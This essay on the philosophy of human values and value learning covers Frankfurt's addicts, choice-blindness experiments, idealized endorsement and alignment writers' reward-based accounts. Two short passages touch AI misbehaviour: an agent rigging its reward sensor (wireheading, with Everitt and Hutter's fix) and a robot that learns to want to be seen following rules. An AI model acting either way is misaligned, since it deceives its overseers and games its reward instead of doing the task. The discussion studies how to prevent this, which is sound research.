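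Hamza's case seems to favour the ordinary view. If a friend mentioned the coating in the shop, he would presumably be grateful and change his order, as people do when someone points out a mistake. He would look ambivalent only if he kept ignoring coatings after several reminders. Zaid's habit could lead him to care about birds, as spending time with anything might, but someone who sells bird-proof glass has the same habit and may not care about birds at all.

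The idea is still partly right. Aronowitz, citing the philosopher Jeffrey Seidman, holds that caring about someone consists partly in attending to their interests. On that view, a person who never draws the distinctions that matter to a friend does not fully care about that friend. So failing to draw a distinction can count against the claim that someone holds a value, though drawing it is much weaker evidence that they do.

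Suppose a colleague suggests that Masha choose lunch by how spicy it is, and she ends up with a cheeseburger. If she enjoys it and would not mind never thinking in terms of meat and dairy again, then "habit" describes her old question well. If the burger bothers her, or if she would be sorry to lose a question that reminds her of her grandmother's kitchen, part of her former life still matters to her. Aronowitz could object that this test detects values only through feelings and approval, when the point was that they may lie elsewhere. But without some such sign, it is hard to say how Masha's question differs from a shopkeeper's habit of counting in dozens.

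Even if a person's way of dividing options were only a habit, a value learner could not ignore it. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has pointed out that economists who infer preferences from choices have to assume they know which options the chooser had in mind. An assistant that orders Masha's lunch must likewise present her with some set of options. If it asks "meat or dairy?", it will preserve the old division. If it asks "spicy or mild?", she may eat something else, and she might sincerely approve of either lunch.

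## Values as reflectively endorsed judgments

Masha's question about meat and dairy seemed to express a value only if she would be sorry to lose it. This tests whether she endorses it, and several philosophers think endorsement is what makes something a person's value. On their view, a craving that the smoker disowns is not one of the smoker's values, however strong it is.

Anyone who holds this view has to explain what endorsing a desire involves, and why it should count for more than simply having one.

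### Frankfurt's three addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt distinguishes desires by what they are about. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. For Frankfurt, a person's *will* is the desire that leads them to act. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will. Someone curious about addiction might want to feel a craving for heroin and still hope it never leads them to take the drug. That person has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition in its favour.

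Frankfurt imagines three addicts who have the same physical dependence on a drug and cannot resist taking it. The first hates his addiction, tries everything to stop and always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. The second never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. Frankfurt calls him a *wanton*, a class that also includes animals and very young children. A wanton may be clever and plan carefully how to get the drug, but he does not care which desire wins. The third is delighted with his addiction, and if the craving faded he would do what he could to bring it back.

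All three take the drug, so we could not tell them apart from a record of their behaviour. Sotala cites Frankfurt's unwilling addict because the economist's notion of preference cannot account for a desire that its owner wants to lose. On Frankfurt's account, the unwilling addict makes the desire to abstain "more truly his own" by siding with it. He can sensibly complain that the force driving him to the drug is not his own, even though the desire is literally his. The willing addict cannot complain of this, and Frankfurt thinks he may be morally responsible for what he does. Sripada (2017) points out in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that the two cases separate control from self-expression, because both men lack control over taking the drug but differ in whether taking it expresses who they are.

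The addict can form a second-order volition without much thought. Frankfurt notes that people can form such volitions capriciously and on any basis. A teenager who, because a film star drinks whisky, wants a desire for it to determine how he spends his evenings would meet the definition. Frankfurt's account of endorsing a desire therefore doesn't require reflection.

### Watson's reply

Gary Watson asks in *Free Agency* (1975) why a second-order volition should have more authority than other desires, since it is itself a desire. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to win. But he could be as indifferent to whether this third desire is satisfied as the wanton is to which of the first two wins. The same problem would arise for a fourth desire about the third.

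Frankfurt anticipated the regress and thought a person could end it by identifying "decisively" with a desire, after which no question about higher orders remains. Watson finds this arbitrary if it just means that the person refuses to go on asking. He adds that if the commitment itself ends the regress, higher orders are unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. This seems right about ordinary decisions. Someone deciding whether to sit up with a dying parent thinks about the parent, and seldom about which of their own desires they should act on.

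Watson argues instead that valuing and desiring have different sources. A mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath does not value the baby's death even slightly. A squash player who is losing badly may long to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in it. Watson calls the considerations that lead a person to judge what is best, all things considered, their *valuational system*, and the considerations that actually move them to act their *motivational system*. The two have to overlap a good deal, since something that never inclined a person to act would not be one of their values. But the two systems can differ, and then people do things they think are not worth doing. For Watson, a person's values are the aims and principles they would state "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" when describing a good and defensible life.

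A reflective person may well endorse some of what innate drives make attractive. Most people, for example, would think they had lost something if capsules nourished them and they never felt hungry again, because they value eating when hungry, including the hunger itself. On Watson's view, what a drive makes attractive becomes a value through the person's judgment.

Watson is less clear about why judgment should have this privilege. He argues that people can reject some of their principles only by relying on other principles, and that someone who gave up every principle would have no point of view from which to judge. This shows that a person needs some principles, but not that any particular principle should overrule a strong feeling. He also concedes that the coherent "conception of the good" he describes is something of a fiction for most people, and that a desire can temporarily distort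 the judgment meant to assess it.

### Defending answers one never gave

The obvious way to find out what people endorse is to ask them, as Byrnes does. By his definition in *Valence & Normativity*, a man who says he values being a good friend but neglects his friends can still hold that value if he feels bad about the neglect, makes excuses for it, denies it or avoids thinking about it. If he did none of these, Byrnes would conclude that he had been lying or confused. Byrnes also explains why people's sincere statements of their values tend to sound better than their conduct. When someone announces that they are going to quit smoking, they have a vivid sense of how the announcement will sound right then, but only a vague sense of the weeks without cigarettes that would follow.

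Experiments on *choice blindness* raise the worse problem that people may not know what they have endorsed. In 2012 the psychologists Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements in a two-page survey on a clipboard. Some participants rated general principles, and others rated statements on topical issues such as prostitution. Two of the statements were printed on a top layer that covered versions with the opposite meaning. When participants turned the page, glue on the back of the clipboard pulled this layer away and left their ratings next to the reversed statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor everyone's email now appeared to have agreed that they should.

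The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one of the two. Fifty-three percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had originally said for at least one reversed statement.

Hall, Johansson, Strandberg and others repeated the trick with political opinions during the campaign for Sweden's 2010 general election, when a left-wing and a right-wing coalition were in a close race. Participants said how they meant to vote and answered questions on which the coalitions disagreed. An experimenter then used sleight of hand to swap some of the answers so that the total put each participant in the opposite camp. The participants noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the altered total as their own. When the researchers asked again about voting,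 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions, including some who had been undecided from the start. In opinion polls at the time, at most 10% of voters appeared open to switching.

These results suggest that questionnaires are an unreliable guide to a person's values. They also weaken the assumption that a fluent explanation shows settled conviction, because participants fluently explained positions they had rejected minutes before. But they cast less doubt on endorsement itself than they first appear to. A person who sees a mark in their own handwriting has fairly good evidence that they meant it, and may trust it over a vague memory. People could also easily have had weak opinions on many of the questions. The experiments don't show that the trick would work on someone's resolve to stop drinking after ten years of trying, or on a mother's view that she ought not to drown her child.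 They do show that a good deal of what people sincerely endorse is shallow, and that neither they nor an interviewer can easily tell which part.

### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

A conviction can also be deep, stable and wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is theft. When they think they are nearing free territory, his conscience torments him, because Jim's owner never harmed Huck and he is helping to rob her. Jim says he will get his children out of slavery too, by having someone steal them if necessary. Huck is appalled, since the children belong to a man he doesn't even know. He paddles off to turn Jim in, but when two armed men hunting for runaways ask who is on the raft, he can't bring himself to tell them. He says the man is white and lets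 them believe he has smallpox, so they keep away. Afterwards Huck reproaches himself for being too weak to do right.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made the episode a standard example in 1974. Like the smoker's craving, Huck's sympathy for Jim is ego-dystonic. In Watson's terms, the sympathy belongs to Huck's motivational system, while the rule about property belongs to his valuational system. A machine that served Huck's endorsed values would therefore have helped him hand Jim over.

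The view that people's values are what they actually endorse can be defended by saying that Huck had bad values, since the view concerns what a person values and not what is right. But on this view, his loyalty to Jim is like the squash player's urge to swing the racquet, something that merely happened to him. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, whose dopamine-based theory of desire is described above, argued in 1999 that Huck deserves praise for protecting Jim because the act expresses something deep in him, even though he disowns it. Most readers of the novel seem to agree, and think that Huck cares about Jim and has misunderstood himself.

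Bennett did not conclude that people should always follow their feelings. He compared Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who told SS officers that they had to overcome their natural sympathies to do their duty. In both cases sympathy was a better guide than principle, but sympathy would also lead a parent to spare a child a painful injection the child needs. It is hard to see how anyone could tell when sympathy is a good guide without thinking about it, which is why most defenders of the reflective view appeal to what people would endorse if they thought better, rather than what they actually endorse.

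### Endorsement under better conditions

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that, for Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when a person imagines the thing as fully as possible. People can therefore fall short in two ways. They may fail to desire what they want to desire, as the unwilling addict does, or they may value something that isn't a value because they have never fully imagined it.

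On Lewis's theory, Huck may value helping Jim even though he now regrets his sympathy. He has thought about Jim's owner losing her property, but if he also imagined, hour by hour, what going back would be like for Jim, he might well come to want that sympathy. Defining values by what people desire to desire needs some care, because the person who is curious about addiction wants to desire heroin without valuing it at all. Presumably the definition should count only cases in which someone wants the desire for its own sake, not as a way of finding something out.

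Murphy (1999) compares several theories of this type and finds that they all replace a person's actual desires with hypothetical ones but differ over the conditions under which the person would have them. Henry Sidgwick and Peter Railton suppose full information, while Richard Brandt includes only established facts. Only Railton treats the informed self as an adviser, asking about its second-order desires, that is, what it would want the actual self to want. This matters because the two selves have different needs. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie is ill and dehydrated without knowing it, and longs for a glass of milk, which would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew everything relevant would not need to find out what was wrong, but he would want the real Lonnie to want clear liquids.

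Neither Lewis's theory nor Railton's guarantees that different people would end up valuing the same things. Lewis says that values are what "we" would be disposed to value, and if people's dispositions differ enough, "we" may shrink to the speaker alone. He admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if people had been different. He also did not expect perfect imagination to remove conflicts within one person. Nolan quotes his belief that even God could not pursue some values without betraying others.

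Michael Smith (1989), writing in the same symposium as Lewis, tries to secure agreement through the conditions he places on deliberation. On his account, an act is right if a person would desire to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One candidate principle is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, you have some reason to do so. If that principle is valid in the way that logic is, every rational person who deliberated properly would want to help Jim, wherever they grew up. But Smith does not prove that any such principle is valid. He accepts that if none is, claims that an act is right are strictly speaking false, unless people revise what they mean by "right".

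In Rawls's reflective equilibrium, a person starts from the principles and particular judgments they already have. Where two of these conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure until everything fits, and nothing is exempt from revision. Huck's principle is that helping a slave escape is theft, and his particular judgment is that he cannot give up Jim. He could resolve the conflict by dropping the principle or by hardening himself against Jim, and Rawls's procedure does not by itself forbid the latter. Instead, Huck reasons that he would have felt just as bad if he had turned Jim in, and decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest.

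### Yudkowsky's procedure

Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004) would have an AI work out what humanity as a whole would endorse under idealized conditions. He wanted to leave room for moral growth, so that an AI would not make the errors of its time permanent. He also hoped to remove any motive to fight over whose values the AI would have. To illustrate extrapolation, suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knew this would give Fred box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

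1. The AI models the people now alive, including their wishes about what sort of people to be.
2. It predicts what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the person they wish they were.
3. It also predicts how these people would change by developing together, since people correct and influence one another.
4. It keeps track of what could make a prediction a poor guide. Yudkowsky calls uncertainty about where the extrapolation leads *spread*, a person's conflicts with themselves *muddle*, and the difficulty that the present person would have in understanding or accepting the result *distance*.
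5. It combines the results and looks for wishes that agree. Strong wishes count for more, and it takes less agreement to stop the AI from doing something than to make it act.
6. The AI acts only where the wishes agree, and it follows people's extrapolated wishes about how to extrapolate and interpret them. This may include replacing the procedure with a better one.

Yudkowsky presented this as a way for a powerful AI to get started, not as a description of the best possible society. The sixth step makes the proposal unusually modest, since an AI that found no agreement would do nothing. How much the AI could do therefore depends on how far people would agree, and Byrnes doubts that they would agree on much. He thinks people have the same kinds of innate drives in different strengths, so that one person feels compassion more strongly and another feels a stronger wish to be admired. Moral questions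 often require weighing such motives against each other, and he expects that thoughtful people would reach importantly different conclusions even after unlimited reflection.

Sotala's more basic complaint is that proposals of this kind never define the values they are meant to extrapolate. The procedure starts from what people wish, but Yudkowsky does not specify what in a brain counts as a wish. Huck's sympathy for Jim and his belief that he ought to turn Jim in are both candidates. If the AI treats the belief as the wish and the sympathy as an obstacle, making Huck more like the person he wishes he were would make him better at sending people back to slavery. Giving Huck more knowledge might then undo the damage, but the second step does not specify the order of the improvements.

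### Too many ideal selves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had long taken some version of idealized endorsement as his best guess about value, argues that the choice of idealization is a problem for the whole approach. He begins with a robot whose programmers have written the goal "maximize paperclips" into its code. They could make the robot cleverer and better informed, then check that the goal was unchanged. People instead have a tangle of desires, habits and opinions, which idealization is supposed to turn into a definite set of values. So nobody can pick the right idealization by checking that it preserves a person's values, because the person has no definite values to compare until the idealization is complete.

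The idea seems more secure than it is because its best-known examples are easy. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing that the puppy is a machine that feels nothing. If he knew, he would stop caring in that way. Like Fred with his boxes, Alfred has a false belief that information can correct. But Harriet, who enjoys the thought of a colleague suffering and wishes she didn't, has no such false belief. A procedure that removes her cruelty favors one of her desires over another. Giovanni thinks that he must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, that he may buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these opinions to be consistent, but logic doesn't determine which.

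Sometimes it is unclear whether an experience would inform a person or corrupt them. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic. If her ideal self must have full information, it has to read the novel. Before reading it, she regards the novel as a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes. Carlsmith thinks there may be no fact about which view is correct.

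Carlsmith considers three possible sources of an answer. First, facts about the world might make one procedure privileged, and full information is the best candidate. But a person who knew every fact would still have to settle conflicts like Harriet's, and would be very unlike the person they started as. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who recommends filling the world with vast patterns of reflected light for reasons no human could follow. He would find it hard to know whether this being had discovered what he really cared about or had become a stranger.

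Alternatively, the person could choose the procedure using their *present* attitudes, so that the ideal self is whoever they now want to become. But many people are as divided about that as they are about everything else. This approach also makes their present opinions about reflection immune from correction, even though people often reject a method of reasoning because it would have them give up something they love. And it gives desires about oneself priority over other desires without justification, which is the same objection Watson raised against Frankfurt.

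That leaves the attitudes of the *idealized* self, but using them to choose how to idealize is circular, because they depend on the procedure chosen. Requiring only that the person who emerges from each procedure be glad to have gone through it is far too weak a test. The person who became an egoist by reading the novel is glad to have read it, and brainwashing can leave its victim grateful.

Carlsmith allows that people might reach much the same values whichever reasonable procedure they follow. But the argument shows that we can't simply assume they must, as the analogy with discovering a fact requires. Smith's principles of reason would provide an independent standard, if anyone could show that they were valid. Without such a standard, two ideal versions of the same person could want incompatible things without either being mistaken.

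### Reflection that changes its own rules

Byrnes argues that such disagreement is to be expected because people have no fixed rules for reflecting on their values. Mathematicians who accept the same axioms and rules of inference, by contrast, are committed to the same theorems, whatever order they prove them in. People have preferences about *how* to think as well as about what to want, such as a liking for rigour or for trusting their gut, and these preferences change as they reflect. In *Valence & Normativity* he observes that once someone starts to like a certain way of thinking, the rules change for every later step. Reflection might therefore reach different conclusions depending on how it began, or cycle without reaching one.

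Suppose a woman is wondering whether to put her sister ahead of strangers who need help more. One essay she might read persuades its readers to trust their strongest moral intuitions over tidy theories. Another persuades its readers to discount any intuition that evolution would have produced anyway. If she reads the defence of intuition first, she will probably find the evolutionary essay less convincing than her loyalty to her sister, and reject it for that reason. If she reads the evolutionary essay first, she may already distrust that loyalty when she reads the defence of intuition, and so find little in it to persuade her. Her conclusion may therefore depend on the order in which she reads the same two essays, and more information of the same kind would not tell her which order was right.

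This example is invented, but a later choice-blindness experiment suggests that reasoning can move people in a similar way. In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues reversed some of 140 participants' answers on political issues. Some participants only confirmed the altered answers, while others also gave arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, both groups had shifted towards the false answers, but those who had given arguments had shifted considerably more. The researchers found the same pattern with 232 new participants.

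A fully informed person would remember what they had written and could not fall for the trick, so in that narrow sense choice blindness does not undermine idealized endorsement. But the later result concerns reasoning itself. People came to believe something partly by arguing for it, and every proposed idealization has people do a great deal of arguing. If the positions they happen to defend early on become more attractive as a result, more reflection could lead two copies of the same person to views that are further apart. The experiment followed people for only a week and used mild political questions, so nobody knows whether such effects would cancel out or build up over a lifetime of careful thought. They already matter for any real attempt to approximate an ideal, because ordinary people would be doing the reflecting.

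Partial agreement among a person's possible ideal selves may be enough for many purposes. Carlsmith points out that some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly where baldness begins. Few of his possible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. The same is probably true of the smoker's craving, since it is hard to think of a sensible way of reflecting that would leave the smoker glad to have it. Ideal selves would disagree on questions such as how much to give to strangers, on which thoughtful people already differ.

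When a person's ideal selves disagree, following one of them is risky. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that the size of the risk depends on how settled the person's views already are. Someone with no firm view on a question has little to lose by deferring to a long process of reflection. But a person deeply committed to protecting animals could lose that commitment through a process whose result was partly arbitrary, which would be a loss by their current values.

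Carlsmith proposes treating ideal selves as advisers whom a person may ignore. He would readily listen to a ghostly version of himself that was not much cleverer than he is but could visit any place and time and see how his actions affected other people. He trusts the imagined advisers less as they become stranger. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own ideal self might be someone like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to refuse that self's advice. That is surely true, but the friend recoils from the thought without having concluded through ideal reflection that he should refuse, much as Huck recoiled when the two men asked who was on the raft.

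## How reward and reflection act on each other

Carlsmith's friend rejected an imagined conclusion of reflection because the thought of it felt terrible. People also overrule feelings after thinking about where they came from. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of AI alignment, think this happens because people treat reward as evidence about what they value. Byrnes thinks that reward, mostly from one social drive, determines which desires people endorse.

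### Learning about one's own values

People often say things like "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I tried it and it was dull." In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell take such remarks at face value, as admissions of a false belief about one's own values rather than reports that one urge has replaced another. A rat can learn to approach a light without having any beliefs about what it values.

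It is not obvious what could count as evidence for beliefs about values, since facts about how the world is do not show how it ought to be. Wentworth and Lorell propose that reward is this evidence. By "values" they mean a structure in the mind for which a person's statements, choices and pleasures are only rough proxies. De Font-Reaulx gives reward a similar role, but Wentworth and Lorell emphasize that people may hold beliefs about their values in the same system as all their other beliefs. If so, learning an ordinary fact can change what someone thinks they value.

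Their example is a plate of escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tries it for the first time, enjoys the taste, and concludes that escamoles are good. A companion then explains that they are ant larvae. The diner pictures the larvae squirming, feels disgust, and thinks less of the dish. Another companion says that escamoles are very healthy. Hearing this brings no reward, but the diner already believes that health is valuable, so their opinion of the dish rises by ordinary inference. Finally, the diner reflects that they automatically recoil from putting insects in their mouth, so the disgust is weak evidence about what they value. Their opinion of the dish partly recovers, although they may still feel queasy.

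Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*. Some invented probabilities illustrate it. Let V be the claim that the diner's values really do count against eating escamoles, and let D be the disgust. Before hearing about the larvae, the diner gives V a probability of 20%. They assume that disgust would be 90% likely if V were true and 10% likely if it were false. After feeling disgust, they should believe V with probability

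$$P(V\mid D)=\frac{0.9\times 0.2}{0.9\times 0.2+0.1\times 0.8}\approx 0.69$$

Then they remember their aversion to insects, and realize that disgust would have been 60% likely even if V were false:

$$P(V\mid D)=\frac{0.9\times 0.2}{0.9\times 0.2+0.6\times 0.8}\approx 0.27$$

The feeling is the same in both calculations, but a better explanation of it brings the probability most of the way back to 20%.

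But the pleasant taste presumably has a fixed cause too, such as an innate liking for fat. If an innate cause were enough to discount a reward, the diner should discount the taste along with the disgust. On Byrnes's view, all reward comes from innate circuits, so no reward would be left as evidence of a person's values. Wentworth and Lorell therefore need a way to tell which rewards reflect those values and which are interference.

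### Values as real as Harry Potter

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024) describes a television showing a strange computer-generated object called a squirgle. The squirgle exists only in the video, but a viewer can still predict that a shiny spot on it will be there later, or discover a scratch they had missed, because all the images fit together as pictures of one object. Harry Potter is a "thing" in the same sense, since readers can learn about him and be wrong about him although he never existed.

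Wentworth and Lorell claim that values are fictional in this way too. On their account, a person's values are the consistent valuation that would most compactly summarize the reward signals in their brain, and the person learns about that valuation through those signals. They accept that there might be no consistent valuation that summarizes the signals well, in which case people's beliefs about their values would not be about anything.

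On this view, a change in a person's values differs from a discovery about them. Ageing and pregnancy change a person's values because they alter the person's rewards for years. But someone who expects to enjoy power at other people's expense, and then feels squeamish when the chance comes, may discover that they would always have felt that way. A drug rush is like half of a television screen turning blue. Viewers know that televisions break like that, so they don't conclude that half of the squirgle on the screen has become a blue square.

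The account also has a sensible implication for the salt-starved rats. A commenter objected that, under this account, the rats would switch overnight from disvaluing salt to valuing it. The reply was that if a constant concern for the body's internal balance best summarizes the rewards, the rats valued that balance all along.

Addiction is a harder case for the view that a person's values are a compact summary of their reward signals. A single drug rush may be a fault in those signals, but a rush every day for ten years is one of their most regular features, and a compact summary would probably have to include it. An unwilling addict would then value heroin and be mistaken in denying it. Compactness can separate steady patterns from occasional faults, but an addict may disown a steady pattern too.

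### Evidence that an agent can fake

Wentworth and Lorell say that treating reward as evidence helps people to avoid *wireheading*, which means tampering with the reward signal instead of pursuing what it is supposed to indicate. They credit an idealized version of their model to Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. It describes a machine that tries to discover the true utility function u, which scores states of the world by how good they are. When the machine observes reward r in state s, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

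$$P(u\mid r,s)=\frac{P(r\mid u,s)\,P(u)}{\sum_{u'}P(r\mid u',s)\,P(u')}$$

P(u) is the probability the machine assigned to u before seeing the reward. P(r | u, s) is 1 if u gives state s the score r and 0 otherwise, so each reward eliminates every candidate that gives the state a different score. The denominator is the probability of that reward averaged over all the candidates.

A chess-playing machine could learn in this way which positions count as wins, but it could also rig its sensor to report a win whatever happened on the board. Everitt and Hutter prove that a machine that takes its sensor at face value in this formula ranks its actions exactly as a plain reward maximizer does, so it has the same incentive to rig the sensor. They remove the incentive by adding a rule that the machine may take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe match those implied by its present beliefs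 about u. Rigging breaks this rule because the machine would be certain of seeing a win in positions that it doubts are wins. They compare rigging to looking in the fridge for milk while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

Treating reward as evidence is therefore not enough to prevent wireheading. An agent also needs the rule, or some other way to doubt its own evidence, as the diner doubted the disgust. The origin of this doubt in people is the part of their account that Wentworth and Lorell explain least.

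### The sadist who rejects cruelty

One commenter on the escamoles essay described a sadist who feels good whenever they hurt somebody but does not want to hurt people and avoids doing so. The sadist seems to value refraining, even though the pleasure looks like evidence that they value cruelty. One of the essay's two authors replied that this is another case of explaining away. A sadist who is sure that they innately enjoy cruelty can attribute the reward to that, and lower the probability that they really value causing pain.

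This reply assumes that the sadist already sides with the reluctance. The reluctance presumably has causes in the reward system too, so a sadist could just as well explain the reluctance away and conclude that they value cruelty. The compactness test doesn't help either, because a lifelong pleasure in cruelty is a regular pattern.

Wei Dai, who writes about metaethics and AI alignment, raised a similar case in response to Wentworth's *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025). That essay measures people's values by the "yumminess" they feel when they imagine something, and contrasts these values with Goodness, meaning whatever a culture tells people they should value. Dai described a sadist who takes great pleasure in torturing animals, though everyone has taught the sadist that it is wrong, and asked whether cruelty was then one of the sadist's values and kindness merely part of Goodness. Wentworth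 answered that the sadist would have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping friends. But he said that if almost all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should torture a lot of animals.

Wentworth allows that a lesson learned from others can become one of a person's values once the thought of it produces the right feeling. A sadist who has come to love the idea of being gentle therefore values both gentleness and cruelty. But the two compete like any other attractions, and the sadist's rejection of cruelty gets no special weight. Someone who thinks that rejection deserves special weight will find this answer worse than the earlier one, though it is more consistent.

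### How imagined approval makes people want to want things

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes explains why people side with some of their desires. He traces most of the desires people endorse to Approval Reward, which his proposed social circuit produces in a person when a friend is thinking about them.

Suppose a man is talking to Zoe, whom he admires. His brain produces reward if she seems pleased with him and negative reward if she seems displeased. The circuit that produces this reward takes its input from learned associations, so it also responds when Zoe is absent and he imagines her reaction. This response is weaker, but he can trigger it at any time by thinking about how he appears to others. Byrnes guesses that most people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing.

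The circuits that produce the man's rewards respond to his thoughts, even though Zoe cannot read his mind. When he thinks of himself as someone who *wants* to help a neighbour, the thought carries a faint sense of how Zoe would react to it, which makes it rewarding before he has helped anyone. Thinking of himself as someone who wants another cigarette may be unpleasant for the same reason. A desire can therefore be attractive while the thought of having it is not, which makes the desire ego-dystonic rather than ego-syntonic.

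Byrnes imagines someone who enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone. If this person's friends admire solitary walks and find reading embarrassing, skipping a walk to read will feel like giving in to an addiction. If the friends instead admire the well-read, the same person will blame an evening spent walking on restlessness. The two pleasures are equally strong in both cases, but the friends' opinions help determine which one the person calls a real desire and which an urge. The person will also use willpower, and perhaps therapy or drugs, to support the one they endorse.

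### An agent without Approval Reward

Byrnes contrasts this with an agent that lacks Approval Reward. The main effect of wanting something is being more likely to get it, so an agent that wants a cure for cancer next year has a reason to keep wanting the cure until then. Its desires about its own desires come from this means-end reasoning and match what it already wanted. Reflection may help it find better ways to get what it wants, but Byrnes does not expect its desires to change much. People, by contrast, can use the desires they endorse to plan against their urges, which sometimes changes their behaviour a great deal.

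Rewarding an agent for good conduct would not by itself produce the human pattern. Byrnes expects that if a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed her robot following the rules, the robot would end up wanting people to notice it following the rules. The robot's reward depends only on what she sees it do, whereas human Approval Reward also depends on what a person thinks when nobody is watching.

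The claim that an agent's self-reflective desires would only echo its other desires is a little too strong when those desires conflict. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes explains that the smoker dislikes the urge to smoke because it gets in the way of quitting, an explanation that doesn't involve approval. An agent that wanted both nicotine and a long life could likewise dislike either desire for getting in the way of the other. Byrnes accepts that such an agent might be torn, but thinks it would probably keep dividing its resources between the two aims. It would have no reason to regard either desire as more its own, which makes it rather like Frankfurt's wanton.

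### What people say and what they do

Byrnes uses "values" to mean whatever people say when asked what their values are. That fits this account, because speaking brings the imagined listener to mind. Invented numbers show how the smoker can sincerely announce a plan to quit and still light up later. Suppose that being a person who quits has a valence of +5 for the smoker and that missing a cigarette has a valence of −5. While the smoker is talking to friends, self-image might get 80% of the weight, so the announcement scores +3. On the balcony a week later, the craving might get 80%, so abstaining scores −3, even though neither valence has changed.

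Byrnes writes in *Valence & Normativity* that values in his sense can have "precious little influence" on what people do. Seeing a plan as honest or kind makes it somewhat more attractive, but other features of the plan are often more vivid when the person acts.

A commenter on *Human Values ≠ Goodness* reported that helping sick friends was one of his considered values, but that the thought of buying groceries for one and leaving them on the doorstep was merely annoying. Helping sick friends is plainly one of his values by Byrnes's definition, but it may not be by Wentworth's unless the thought of the friend getting better appeals to him. Most people would surely agree with the commenter that it is one of his values. But a definition based on what people say has all the problems that the choice-blindness experiments revealed.

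### Where the two accounts disagree

Huckleberry Finn illustrates the difference. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, Huck falsely believes that he cares more about the property rights of Jim's owner than about Jim, and his feelings when the two armed men question him are evidence against that belief. He resembles the person who expected to enjoy power and turned out to be squeamish. On Byrnes's account, Huck need not be mistaken about himself. He disowns his sympathy for Jim because the people whose opinions he has absorbed would despise it, and the sympathy comes from a different social drive. If he moved to a town of abolitionists and came to admire them, he might start to endorse his sympathy without learning anything new about Jim.

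The accounts also disagree about whether people first judge a reward unreliable or first disown the desire for it. Wentworth and Lorell say that a person recognizes a drug rush as unreliable evidence and therefore does not treat it as a sign of their values. Byrnes replied under *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* that some people say the drug is wonderful and that they want it, while others say that it is hacking their reward system. In his view, the second group disowns the desire first, because the thought of themselves pursuing the drug seems bad, and calls the reward unreliable as a result.

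He gave the example of someone whose allergy pill makes them drowsy. At first they treat the drowsiness as an intrusion on their plans. Later they decide that they are tired, the work can wait, and they want to go to bed. They knew about the pill throughout, so new evidence cannot explain why they came to accept the drowsiness as their own. Wentworth answered that the accounts are mostly compatible, because a person can receive one reward from a thing and another from the thought of pursuing it, and can learn about both. That is true, but it does not explain why the reward from the thought should decide what counts as interference with the reward from the thing.

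If Wentworth and Lorell are right, explaining a reward should change how much people value its source, even if the reward feels the same as before. Someone who learns that a café adds a drug to its coffee should value the coffee less, in proportion to how well the drug explains the pleasure. Byrnes's account does not require this proportion, but it predicts that people will endorse different desires when they come to admire different people, even if they have learned nothing new about the desires themselves.

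Wentworth and Lorell also differ from Byrnes on why people are often glad that their values have changed. They see many of these changes as discoveries, and people generally welcome having a mistake corrected. Byrnes thinks people accept changes that their friends would admire. His account suggests that members of a community that prized constancy would be less willing to see their values change. He notes that Approval Reward can also slow change by influencing whom a person admires.

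Nobody seems to have tested these predictions directly, and the available evidence is slight. One reader of Byrnes's essay reported deliberately replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character they chose. They said they began to feel proud of selfish actions, which had almost never happened before, and that the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them. Although this is only one person's self-report, it is what Byrnes would predict. On the rival account, one might expect the reader to discount pride they had arranged themselves.

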